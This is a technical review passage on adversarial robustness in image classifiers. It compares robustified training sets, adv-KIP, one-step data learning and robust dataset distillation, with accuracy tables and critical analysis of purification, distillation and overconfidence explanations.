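| | Ilyas and colleagues | Tsilivis and colleagues | Li and colleagues, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network | ResNet-50 | simple CNN, AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Training | stochastic gradient descent | Adam, up to 2,000 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Augmentation | yes | no | yes |
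| Choice of settings | search over 24 combinations | by PGD accuracy | common defaults |
| Attack | PGD and Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | AutoAttack |
| Clean accuracy | 85.40% | 57.07% to 72.36% | 81.79% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ2, about 0.25 | 48.20% | 7.21% to 26.33% | – |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ2, about 0.5 | 21.85% | 0.19% to 6.94% | 18.93% |

The norm and the radius explain only the most dramatic results. A score of 0.00% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 is hardly surprising for images of this kind. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* got 2.0% at that radius with nothing stronger than targeted PGD, on a ResNet-50 trained with images from an $\ell_\infty$ source. The 2019 team never claimed robustness to changes that large. But Tsilivis and colleagues used the public dataset with the same norm and nearly the same radii as in 2019, and their networks still did much worse than the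 2019 ones.

The switch from PGD to AutoAttack can't explain much of the gap either, if the 2019 network was an ordinary one, and the evidence that it was is fairly good. The overconfidence that Tsilivis and colleagues found makes cross-entropy attacks fail but not score-based ones, so the two kinds give very different results. In 2019, PGD with cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner attack both levelled off at 48.27%. Accuracy also fell steeply as the radius grew, to 21.85% at 0.5 for the image-started dataset. At that radius, the simple CNN trained on the published images seemed to keep 63.73%. If PGD had been missing the 2019 network's adversarial examples, the network should have looked more robust than it did. Li and colleagues got 18.93% under AutoAttack with a smaller network and a different source model, only about three points below the 21.85%.

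Augmentation explains a large part of the gap, because leaving it out lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy at radius 0.5 by about 11 points. But even without augmentation the ResNet-18 scored 8.24%, while three of the four networks in the 2022 study were below 1% at the same radius. Architecture may account for some of this difference, since those networks were smaller or older designs with lower clean accuracy, although the same designs became reasonably robust with adversarial training. The long runs with Adam and the selection by PGD accuracy may also account for some of it. Both changed together with the architecture, so the published results can't separate these effects. A single run of the simple CNN with augmentation and a short schedule would have helped a good deal to separate them.

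The 2022 failure therefore concerns the training recipe as much as the dataset. It still counts against the stronger reading of the 2019 result, that robustified data should make any reasonable standard training robust. Adversarial training still worked with small networks and without augmentation, while training on robustified images did not. The best-supported figure is roughly 20% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 for a residual network trained with augmentation, against 70.90% under PGD for the adversarially trained 2019 network. The commonly quoted 48% at 0.25 has less direct support. Neither later team ran AutoAttack at that radius on a network trained with augmentation, so the figure rests on the 2019 team's own long attacks and on the close agreement at 0.5.

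## Learning a robust training set directly

The robustification procedure only matches activations in a robust source model and never measures the robust accuracy of a network trained on the resulting images. A more direct approach optimizes the training images for that accuracy. Two 2022 methods did this with full-size or nearly full-size datasets. The robust accuracy of one collapsed under AutoAttack, while the other reportedly kept 59.52% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25. Later work has mostly used tiny sets of 1 to 50 images per class.

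### Choosing the data instead of the weights

Adversarial training looks for weights whose loss stays low on attacked images. The data-based version looks for a training set $D$ that leads standard training to such weights:

$$\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta(D),x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta(D)$ is the weights that standard training on $D$ produces. The attack perturbs ordinary photographs $x$, not the images in $D$, because the trained network has to withstand attacks on real photographs. The images in $D$ can look like anything, and making them doesn't require an adversarially trained source model.

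$D$ affects the loss only through $\theta(D)$, so the best possible dataset can at most match the best weights that adversarial training could find. But a dataset is more convenient. Anyone can train on it without running attacks during training, and *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that a dataset is easier to share than a model, which ties its users to one architecture and software framework.

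Improving $D$ requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the training images, which has to be computed back through all of training. That means storing tens of thousands of weight updates, which takes too much memory, so both 2022 teams replaced training with something easier to differentiate. Tsilivis and colleagues used a formula for the result of training, and Wu and colleagues used a single weight update.

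### adv-KIP: a formula in place of training

The method of Tsilivis and colleagues is called adv-KIP, after *Kernel Inducing Points* (KIP), an earlier algorithm for compressing datasets. Both use kernel regression, which makes a prediction by comparing an input with every training image. For training images $X_S$ with labels $Y_S$, the prediction is

$$\hat f(x)=K(x,X_S)\,K(X_S,X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S$$

$K(x,X_S)$ contains the similarity of $x$ to each training image, and the inverse matrix corrects for training images that resemble one another. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. There is no training loop, so the effect of any pixel in $X_S$ on any prediction can be computed by differentiating the formula.

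The formula can stand in for a neural network if the similarity measure is the *neural tangent kernel*, $k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$. Two images count as similar if a weight change that raises the network's output on one also raises it on the other. In the limit of infinitely wide networks and small learning rates, this similarity stays constant during training, and kernel regression gives the output of the trained network. Real networks have finite width and change their features as they learn, so the formula only approximates their output.

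On CIFAR-10, adv-KIP works as follows.

1. Take 40,000 training images, the same number from each class, as the first version of $D$.
2. Draw 10,000 target images from the training data.
3. Attack the targets with PGD, using the gradients of the kernel predictor. The team used steps of 2/255 within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked targets and adjust the images and labels in $D$ to lower it. A label can turn from a class name into a list of ten numbers.
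5. Repeat from step 2 for up to a few hundred rounds, and stop when robust accuracy on held-out images no longer rises.

This small example of step 4 uses invented numbers. Suppose $D$ holds a single image $s$ with label 1, each image has two values, and similarity is the dot product $x\cdot x'$. The prediction for an image $x$ is then $s\cdot x/(s\cdot s)$. Both $s$ and the target start as $(1,\,0.2)$, and the attacker can change each value by up to 0.3. The attacker lowers both values of the target by 0.3, which gives $(0.7,\,-0.1)$, and the prediction falls from 1 to 0.65.

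Following the gradient of the squared error in small steps takes $s$ to about $(0.69,\,0.06)$, where the attacked prediction is 1 again. The fragile second value has shrunk by about 70% and the first by about 30%, so the predictor now relies less on the fragile one. But $s$ is also shorter, which makes every prediction larger. Shrinking $s$ to $(0.65,\,0.13)$ in its original proportions would also have brought the attacked prediction to 1, without changing any decision. Some of the fall in attacked loss can therefore come from larger predictions. Lowering the loss this way is harder with many targets, since squared error also penalises predictions that overshoot.

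### Kernel results

The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images for kernel predictors fitted to the optimised data. Depth is the number of layers in the network that the kernel corresponds to.

| Data | Kernel | Images in $D$ | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional, 3 layers | 5,000 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 96.31% | 76.62% |
| MNIST | fully connected, 7 layers | 30,000 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 97.21% | 50.34% |
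| CIFAR-10 | fully connected, 2 layers | 40,000 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 59.65% | 20.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected, 3 layers | 40,000 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 60.14% | 36.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected, 3 layers | 40,000 | ℓ2 1.0 | 59.84% | 29.63% |

A three-layer kernel had 0.07% robust accuracy when fitted to the original MNIST images and 42.94% when fitted to 40,000 optimised ones, while its clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The kernel was the same in both cases, so the gain must come from the data. The optimised digits still look much like the originals.

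As a control, the team ran plain KIP, which optimises a dataset for clean accuracy only. Training on its CIFAR-10 sets gave between 0.10% and 2.50% accuracy under a single-step attack, and training on its MNIST sets gave 0%. Compressing a dataset did not by itself produce robustness in these tests, so the attack in step 3 is essential.

The robust accuracies reported for the kernels are probably too high. The team measured them with the same PGD attack used in the optimisation, and found that the predictor's gradients shrank as the data was optimised. On CIFAR-10 with the three-layer kernel, accuracy was 36.44% after one attack step and 36.30% after six. Uninformative gradients could produce this plateau even if the predictor were not robust.

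### From the kernel to real networks

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the CIFAR-10 set made with the three-layer kernel. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same architectures on the original images. All robust accuracies are for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

| Network | Clean, adv-KIP | PGD, adv-KIP | AutoAttack, adv-KIP | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training | AutoAttack, adversarial training |
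|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% | 44.35% | 24.41% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% | 69.69% | 24.88% | 24.09% |
| ResNet-20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 73.95% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

The simple CNN was more accurate on clean images than its adversarially trained counterpart and seemed more than twice as robust under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. The cause is overconfidence, as it was for the team's networks trained on robustified images. Cross-entropy attacks lowered the CNN's accuracy only to 66.33%, while the targeted DLR attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, a simple CNN likewise scored 97.17% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack, whereas adversarial training scored 88.77% under AutoAttack.

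ResNet-20 did not look robust even under PGD. The team suggested that it learns features quite unlike those of a fully connected kernel, which would mean that the images suit only some architectures. Wide fully connected networks, which are the most similar to the kernel, did no better overall than the kernel. The three-layer one had 39.15% accuracy under PGD, slightly more than the kernel, but its clean accuracy was 46.33%, compared with the kernel's 60.14%.

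Some real robustness remains at smaller radii. Under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ radius of 64/255, the four networks had accuracies of 7.48%, 19.27%, 31.41% and 0.69%, in the order of the table. VGG11 kept about two fifths of its correct answers. Adv-KIP did better than the team's $\ell_\infty$ robustified images on three of the four architectures and worse on ResNet-20.

The team also changed the losses used to optimise the data. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR in the inner attack gave accuracies between 0.00% and 2.11% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Using TRADES, an outer loss that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack, gave between 0.00% and 3.58%. These changes probably helped so little because neither addresses the overconfidence that builds up later, when a network trains on the finished images.

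### One training step in place of a full run

Wu and colleagues optimized the training set $D$ using an actual neural network, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They describe three nested problems: training a network on $D$, attacking it, and changing $D$ to lower the loss on the attacked images. The search starts with the original training set as $D$ and the weights of an existing classifier, then works through the images in batches.

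1. Take one ordinary training step on the current robust images, $\theta'=\theta-\gamma\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_{\text{rob}},y)$, with $\gamma=0.01$.
2. Attack the corresponding original photographs with ten steps of PGD against the updated network.
3. Move every pixel value of the robust images by 0.5/255 in whichever direction lowers the updated network's loss on the attacked photographs. The labels stay fixed.

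A first-order expansion shows what the third step is doing. For a small learning rate $\gamma$,

$$L(\theta',x_{\text{adv}},y)\approx L(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y)-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_{\text{rob}},y)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y)$$

The last factor is the gradient that adversarial training would use to update the weights. The loss falls most when the gradient from the robust images points in the same direction. The search therefore alters the images until one step of standard training on them has nearly the same effect as one step of adversarial training.

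This match holds only for the weights that the network passes through during the search. A network that starts from random weights passes through different ones, which the objective doesn't cover. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues instead used the learned images to fine-tune a classifier that had already had standard training. The classifier had little robustness before fine-tuning (9.85% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25), so the images must account for most of what it gained. This result is narrower than the stated aim of a dataset on which *any* naturally trained classifier becomes robust. In further tests, images learned with a ResNet-18 also improved a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50 after fine-tuning.

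### The theorem and its assumptions

Wu and colleagues also proved that their objective selects the right data in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. Here the strong coordinate $x_1$ now equals the label with probability $p$, and the $d$ weak coordinates have mean $\mu y$. The classifier is linear and is trained with the *hinge loss*, $\max\{0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x\}$, plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ on large weights.

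By Goh's formula, the worst $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The data problem becomes

$$\min_{\mathcal{D}'}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\,1-y\,w_{\mathcal{D}'}\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w_{\mathcal{D}'}\|_1\}\right]+\lambda\|w_{\mathcal{D}'}\|_2^2$$

with $w_{\mathcal{D}'}$ the classifier that standard training finds on the new data $\mathcal{D}'$. Suppose it gives a weak coordinate the weight $w_i$. Inside the loss, this adds a random term with an average of at least $(\varepsilon-\mu)|w_i|$. If $\varepsilon\ge\mu$, the average is zero or more, and the random variation can only raise the expected loss, because the hinge is convex. The best weight for every weak coordinate is therefore zero.

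Leaving $x_1$ unchanged and setting every weak coordinate to the constant 1 gives a dataset that leads standard training to such weights. The resulting classifier has accuracy $p$ both on clean inputs and under attacks smaller than 1, whereas standard training on the original data can leave almost no robustness, as Tsipras and colleagues had proved.

The theorem allows any $\varepsilon$ from $\mu$ up to 1, but this range is slightly too wide. At $w_1=0$, the slope of the attacked loss in the positive $w_1$ direction is $1+\varepsilon-2p$, so the strong coordinate gets a positive weight only if $\varepsilon<2p-1$. For $p=0.95$, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.9.

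The proof's strong assumptions are a bigger limitation. The classifier is linear, the coordinates are already separated into strong and weak, and the proof solves both the training problem and the data problem exactly, with full knowledge of the distribution. An appendix extends it from normal distributions to other symmetric ones, but none of the analysis covers the one-step approximation. The theorem shows that the objective has a sensible optimum in this problem, the same dataset one would get by blanking out the weak coordinates by hand. It does not guarantee that the algorithm finds anything similar for photographs.

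### The 59.52% and its baseline

The table shows the robust accuracy under AutoAttack of a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on each CIFAR-10 training set, except for two figures that come from the 2019 paper.

| Training images | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28% | 0.02% | 9.85% | 0.04% |
| Attacked against a standard classifier | 48.21% | 17.86% | 47.05% | 21.33% |
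| Attacked against a robust classifier | 10.51% | 0.21% | 11.68% | 0.39% |
| Robustified images of 2019 | 36.36% | 14.56% | 48.20% (PGD, 2019 network) | 21.85% (PGD, 2019 network) |
| Learned by Wu and colleagues | 54.74% | 26.79% | 59.52% | 27.35% |

Wu and colleagues say that their 59.52% beats the previous best of 48.20% "in the same setting", but the settings differ. They did not rerun the earlier method under AutoAttack. They copied the 48.20% from the 2019 paper, where it is the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and attacked with 1,000 steps of PGD. The difference in attacks does not favor the new method, since AutoAttack would most likely have lowered the 2019 figure, but the differences in network and starting weights might.

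The $\ell_\infty$ columns give a fairer comparison because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on the published 2019 images and ran AutoAttack themselves for those results. The learned images lead by 18 points at 2/255 and by 12 at 4/255. Some of this lead may come from the threat model, since the 2019 images came from a source model trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. Wu and colleagues' 14.56% for the 2019 images is close to the 12.37% in the revised *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, but Tsilivis and colleagues got less than 5% from the same published images at the same radius. This also supports the view that how well robustified images do depends heavily on the training recipe.

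A much simpler dataset is a strong baseline. It consists of ordinary photographs, correctly labeled, that PGD has altered to fool one standard classifier. Fine-tuning on it gave 47.05% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25. The learned images did about 12 points better at that radius and 6 points better at 0.5. If the attacked classifier is also the one that training starts from, this baseline amounts to adversarial training with the adversarial examples generated only once.

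Wu and colleagues left out adversarial training because, they said, it produces a classifier rather than a dataset and they wanted to save time. On one graphics card, learning the CIFAR-10 images took about two hours and fine-tuning at most ten minutes, while adversarial training took more than a day. The accuracy gap is large, though. At a perturbation size of 0.5, the adversarially trained network of 2019 kept 70.90% accuracy under PGD, and AutoAttack would probably lower that by only a few points.

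Smaller versions of the dataset still helped. Fine-tuning on 10% of the images (5,000) gave 42.61% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25, although the starting classifier had already been trained on the full original set. On TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, the main results come from attacks with only ten steps of PGD. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, accuracy was 25.43% under that attack but 15.71% under AutoAttack.

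### Why one method collapsed and the other did not

The two results look contradictory partly because the attacks differ in size. The zero accuracies for adv-KIP were measured at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Wu and colleagues tested only up to 4/255, where their accuracy was already half its value at 2/255, so it would presumably be very low at 8/255.

Even at equal radii, the adv-KIP networks were less robust than those of Wu and colleagues. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, they kept between 0.00% and 6.20% accuracy, compared with 26.79% for Wu and colleagues. At an $\ell_2$ radius of about 0.25, the best adv-KIP network kept 31.41%, compared with 59.52%. Several differences favour Wu and colleagues' method. They made their images with gradients from a real ResNet-18 and then trained a ResNet-18 on them, whereas adv-KIP images have to carry over from a fully connected kernel to convolutional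 networks. They also used random cropping and flipping, weight decay and a short fine-tuning run, which gives the scores less time to grow than adv-KIP's training of up to 2,000 epochs without augmentation. No one has published results for the adv-KIP images under the fine-tuning recipe, or for the Wu images under the long recipe from random weights, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the data.

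*A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation* (2023) treats the two methods together and describes standard training on their datasets as enough for "satisfactory robustness". This is wrong for adv-KIP at the radius it was designed for. The survey also reports that models trained on distilled data tend to be overconfident, which is a good reason to test any learned dataset with attacks that do not depend on the size of the scores.

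### Very small distilled sets

*Dataset distillation* compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class, with the aim that a network trained on them performs almost as well as one trained on the full set. At 1 to 50 images per class, a distilled CIFAR-10 set has 10 to 500 images. Networks trained on so few images are much less accurate even without attacks, so their robust accuracies aren't directly comparable with those of networks trained on 40,000 or 50,000 images.

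*DD-RobustBench* (2024), a benchmark for such sets, found that distilled datasets generally give more robust networks than the original data do, and that smaller sets often do better than larger ones. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, interprets this as challenging the idea that more distilled images always give more security. Part of the explanation may be that a network that has learned very little responds weakly to any change in its input. In the extreme case, a classifier that always answers "cat" keeps its 10% accuracy under every attack.

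Several methods since 2024 build robustness into the distillation:

- GUARD, by Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, penalises curvature of the loss, measured by how much its gradient changes a short way uphill from an image. A loss with little curvature can't rise suddenly nearby. Xue and colleagues claim better accuracy and robustness than standard adversarial training at lower cost.
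- ROME, by Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ROME is Forged in Adversity*, uses the information-bottleneck principle, which is to keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. It aligns the synthetic images with a robust model and pulls the average representation of each class towards that of its attacked images. Zhou and colleagues report gains of nearly 40% under white-box attacks, but in a robustness ratio of their own design, not in accuracy.
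- *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) records how the weights of adversarially trained networks move during training, smooths these paths, and optimises the images so that standard training follows them. This extends over many steps what Wu and colleagues did with one.
- C²R, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, attacks the images and works first on those whose correct class has the smallest lead after the attack. A second loss term pulls each image's representation towards its attacked version and away from other classes.

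ROME and trajectory matching both need a robust network as a model to copy, as the 2019 procedure does.

Li, Ma and colleagues tested several of these sets with a small three-block convolutional network. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. D⁴M is a distillation method that generates images with a diffusion model and has no robustness objective.

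| Images per class | Method | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D⁴M | 23.39% | 14.75% | 7.88% | 1.93% |
| 1 | ROME | 33.25% | 22.22% | 19.37% | 12.24% |
| 1 | C²R | 35.04% | 24.10% | 21.20% | 13.36% |
| 10 | D⁴M | 48.16% | 32.19% | 18.51% | 5.07% |
| 10 | ROME | 47.94% | 28.89% | 16.10% | 2.03% |
| 10 | C²R | 48.31% | 30.56% | 18.95% | 2.31% |
| 50 | D⁴M | 69.81% | 43.00% | 21.77% | 3.50% |
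| 50 | ROME | 60.21% | 38.73% | 18.99% | 3.10% |
| 50 | C²R | 64.73% | 40.67% | 22.49% | 3.56% |

With one image per class, the robust methods clearly do better. With 10 or 50, D⁴M does about as well even though it isn't designed for robustness, and at 1/255 it does better. At 2/255 with 50 images per class, C²R leads D⁴M by 4.0 points under PGD but only 0.7 under AutoAttack. The paper's headline average improvement of 2.8% comes from the results at 2/255 and excludes AutoAttack.

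At 4/255, most of the accuracies are below the 10% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer, and the two above it belong to networks with about 35% clean accuracy. At 8/255, C²R's accuracy under PGD alone was between 0.88% and 4.17%. Larger photographs were no easier. On ImageNette, which has ten ImageNet classes, at 128 by 128 pixels, C²R with ten images per class had 26.10% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 5.10% at 4/255. An older distillation method that matches ordinary training trajectories and has no robustness objective had 23.60% and 4.60%.

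## Purified features or traces of the source model

Wu and colleagues learned their robust training images without an adversarially trained network, so robustness can come from data even when there is no robust model to copy. The images Ilyas and colleagues made in 2019 are harder to interpret because the search that produced them followed the gradients of an adversarially trained source model. A new network trained on them may have learned from the photographs, from that model, or from both. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the source model only selected which features of the photographs to keep.

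### Three accounts and their predictions

On the *purification* account, the source model acts as a filter. Photographs contain fragile patterns that predict the label, and networks learn these patterns under standard training. In the rebuilt images, the patterns no longer predict the label, so a new network learns few of them. Its robustness should then be real and appear in any reasonable architecture.

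On the *distillation* account, the images pass on the source model's own mapping from images to outputs. A new network trained on them should then resemble that particular source, including any quirks that other robust networks don't share.

According to the *overconfidence* account, much of the measured robustness is not real, because networks trained on the robustified dataset give such extreme scores that the usual attacks get no useful gradients. The attacks then fail even though adversarial examples still exist close to the original images.

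| Test | Purification | Distillation | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that work whatever the size of the scores | robustness survives | robustness survives | robustness disappears |
| New network with a different architecture | about as robust | robust, perhaps less so if it differs a lot from the source | PGD scores vary widely |
| Classifier that uses only fragile patterns, tested on robustified images | scores at chance | may beat chance | no prediction |
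| Second robust network, tested on robustified images | scores about as well as the source | scores worse than the source | no prediction |
| Better source model | better images, if it filters better | better images | no prediction |

More than one explanation can be partly right. Overconfidence may inflate the robustness score of a model that has some real robustness, and filtering the images with a trained network may leave traces of that network in them.

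### How much overconfidence explains

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis and colleagues made the strongest case for overconfidence. Their networks had none of the special components that usually cause obfuscated gradients, so they concluded that such gradients can be "a property of the data alone".

Their results on the published $\ell_2$ images fit this account well. PGD scores varied widely across the four architectures, and the simple CNN, which scored highest, had almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack. If the images gave every network similar robustness, the PGD scores should have been close together and ranked the architectures in roughly the same order as AutoAttack did.

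The phrase "the data alone" is too strong, though, because augmentation and a shorter training run left the ResNet-18 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* with some real robustness. Ordinary networks trained on the original photographs also tend to be very confident, but PGD defeats nearly all of them. Confidence by itself therefore doesn't produce high PGD scores, and something in the robustified images must contribute too.

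Tsilivis and colleagues write of "shattering a long standing claim in the community", but elsewhere they say only that the networks fail once the perturbation is large enough. Their results support the milder claim, since VGG11 kept a fair amount of accuracy under AutoAttack at the smaller radius. Overconfidence explains most of the PGD scores in their study, but not the accuracy that remains under AutoAttack, which still needs an explanation.

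### The argument from less information

Ilyas and colleagues defended the purification explanation by noting that the robustified set contains less information about the original training set than that set itself does. A network trained on the robustified set was more robust anyway, so they concluded that robustness can arise from removing features.

For the labels, the argument can be made precise. Let $I(a;y)$ be the mutual information between $a$ and the label $y$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $y$. The search uses the target photograph $x$ only through its activations $g(x)$, and the starting image is unrelated to the label. Therefore

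$$I(x_r;y)\;\le\;I(g(x);y)\;\le\;I(x;y)$$

Rebuilding an image can remove evidence about its label but can't add any. The original photographs therefore contain all the evidence in the rebuilt ones and more, yet a network trained on them was vulnerable to adversarial attacks. On this reasoning, the extra evidence caused the vulnerability.

The inequality treats the source model $g$ as fixed, which weakens the argument. It doesn't limit how much a learner can find out from the images about $g$, which is the product of adversarial training. In the two-value linear example, the rebuilt data carried less information about the class than the originals, but standard training on the rebuilt data returned the source model's weights, which training on the originals would not have done.

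Some of what the source model supplies can't be in the photographs at all. A feature is robust only relative to a norm and a radius, and a collection of photographs contains neither. The theoretical part of the 2019 paper shows how adversarial training brings them in. Ilyas and colleagues studied two classes with normally distributed inputs, means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, the matrix that records how much the values vary. Standard training learns the true covariance and gives the values the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Adversarial training against small $\ell_2$ changes learns the same means but a different covariance:

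$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacker's $\varepsilon$ grows. The result holds for small $\varepsilon$ and a slightly relaxed version of the attacker's problem.

The effect is easy to see with two values that predict the class equally well. The numbers are illustrative, with $1/\lambda=0.1$.

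| | Mean | True variance | Weight, standard training | Variance learned under attack | Weight, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Second value | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.137 | 0.73 |

An attacker can cancel the second value's average signal with a change of 0.1. Standard training still gives the second value ten times the weight of the first, while adversarial training gives it slightly less weight than the first. Adversarial training learns a variance of 0.137 for the second value, almost fourteen times the true variance. This learned variance would change with the attacker's $\varepsilon$, so it isn't a property of the data.

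Suppose a robustified set is built from this adversarially trained classifier. By the algebra of the linear example, a linear discriminant fitted to that set has weights 0.84 and 0.73. Purification and distillation both describe this result. The second value loses its advantage because the images carry a preference that the source model acquired under attack. Ilyas and colleagues similarly describe adversarial training as imposing a prior on the features a classifier learns. If so, the robustified images deliver that prior through data.

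### Images built out of gradients

The strongest argument for distillation is based on how the pixels are computed. Each image starts as noise or an unrelated photograph, which carries no information about its future label. Each of the 1,000 steps then adds a small multiple of a source-model gradient. Apart from the clipping that keeps pixel values in range, the finished image is the starting image plus the sum of these updates, so any relation between its pixels and its label comes from the source model's gradients.

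Ordinary distillation trains the new model to match the source model's output on a fixed image. Robustification instead changes the image until the source model produces a chosen output. In both cases, the new model learns from images paired with outputs that match the source model's.

This method only partly resembles ordinary distillation, because the label comes from the photograph, not the source model. If the source model mistook a cat for a dog, the rebuilt image would have dog-like activations but the label "cat". The source model's mistakes therefore can't enter through the labels, unlike in Wallace's experiment with incorrectly labelled images.

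Ilyas and colleagues accepted the comparison with distillation but denied that they had stored a model's weights in the data. Their aim was to give the data's features a certain structure. They contrasted their method with the original form of dataset distillation, which chooses a much smaller set of synthetic inputs so that a classifier's gradients on them approximate a trained model's weights. Unlike those inputs, robustified images look like natural images, and the search for them uses no information about the network that will later train on them.

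This reply rules out a transfer of weights, but one model can pass its function to another without sharing weights. The 2019 appendix's claim that vulnerability is "mainly a property of the dataset" does not follow either. If the rebuilt images carry traces of the source model, their success shows that one model can teach another through data, but it does not explain why the original photographs produced a vulnerable network.

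In the 2019 discussion, Engstrom and colleagues made a narrower and safer claim by using the robustified set only as a counterexample to theories that blame adversarial vulnerability on a component of standard training. That argument holds even if the dataset is a form of distillation.

A reply that Engstrom and colleagues gave to Wallace also applies here. Whatever the new network picks up from the source model must be useful on real photographs, because the network reaches 85.40% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Li and colleagues compare fragile patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark in the training images that a classifier learns to associate with a class. Marks that existed only in the robustified images would not have helped the network classify ordinary photographs, so any traces of the source model must overlap heavily with real features.

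Some of the best support for purification comes from a dataset made without a robust teacher. Wu and colleagues altered photographs to fool a *standard* classifier, and fine-tuning on them gave considerable robustness, even under AutoAttack. The alterations make the classifier's fragile patterns conflict with the label, which makes them useless or misleading as evidence. The setting differs from the 2019 work because the fine-tuned network already had standard training, but the result shows that making fragile patterns unreliable in the data can produce robustness without a robust model to imitate.

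### What starting from noise reveals

Images that began as noise gave at least as much robustness as images that began as photographs. The method therefore does not depend on remnants of the starting photograph, such as random ship patterns in a frog image, which could train the network to ignore them.

The result is consistent with both remaining explanations. The starting noise contains no fragile photographic patterns, which fits purification. Starting from noise also means that the source model's gradients create the entire frog, which fits distillation.

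When the source model was a standard one, replacing the starting photographs with noise cut the new network's clean accuracy almost in half. Other networks can learn from images made by applying a robust model's gradients to noise, but images made the same way with a standard model are much less useful. A robust source model therefore seems to add patterns that are not specific to that model, although distribution shift may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

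### Networks with other architectures

The 2019 team's main evidence against copied weights is a single sentence saying that other architectures gave "the same results". It names no architectures and gives no accuracies, so readers can't tell from it how different the networks were or how close the results were.

The same paper does report results for five architectures, but for the fixed-shift relabelled images, which came from a standard ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. The team took this as evidence that adversarial examples transfer because networks learn similar fragile features. The experiment concerns fragile patterns from a standard model, but because architecture made a difference there, it would be useful to have the missing comparison across architectures for the robustified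 set.

Even with full results, the argument would rule out only the copying of weights. People often use distillation to copy a function from a large network to a small one with a different architecture.

Later studies tested some of the missing architectures. Tsilivis and colleagues trained four networks on the published images. ResNet-20, the most similar of the four to the ResNet-50 source, had the highest clean accuracy but the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack at the smaller radius. VGG11, which has no residual connections, had the highest AutoAttack accuracy at that radius. This counts against a strong form of distillation, in which the images would work best for networks similar to their source. However, all four networks were trained with the same poor recipe, and a better one might change the order.

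Changing the architecture may also be a weak test. Li and colleagues made adversarial examples for one network and tried them on others. The examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3, all trained with labels, but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks, even when both were ResNet-50s. What a network learns seems to depend more on its training objective than on its architecture, so patterns that carry over to another architecture could still be specific to supervised training.

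Attacks on one objective transfer to another to varying degrees. In one test, a network classified 78.51% of images correctly without an attack. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered this to 70.31%, while a simplified attack that just pushed an image's representation away from its original position lowered it to 33.20%. A direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%.

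Robustified images pass the harder test in one respect, because they remained useful for all the self-supervised methods tested. This fits the purification explanation, since the images evidently contain general visual content and not just information that only similar networks can use. But training on them did not make the self-supervised networks robust.

### Entangled features

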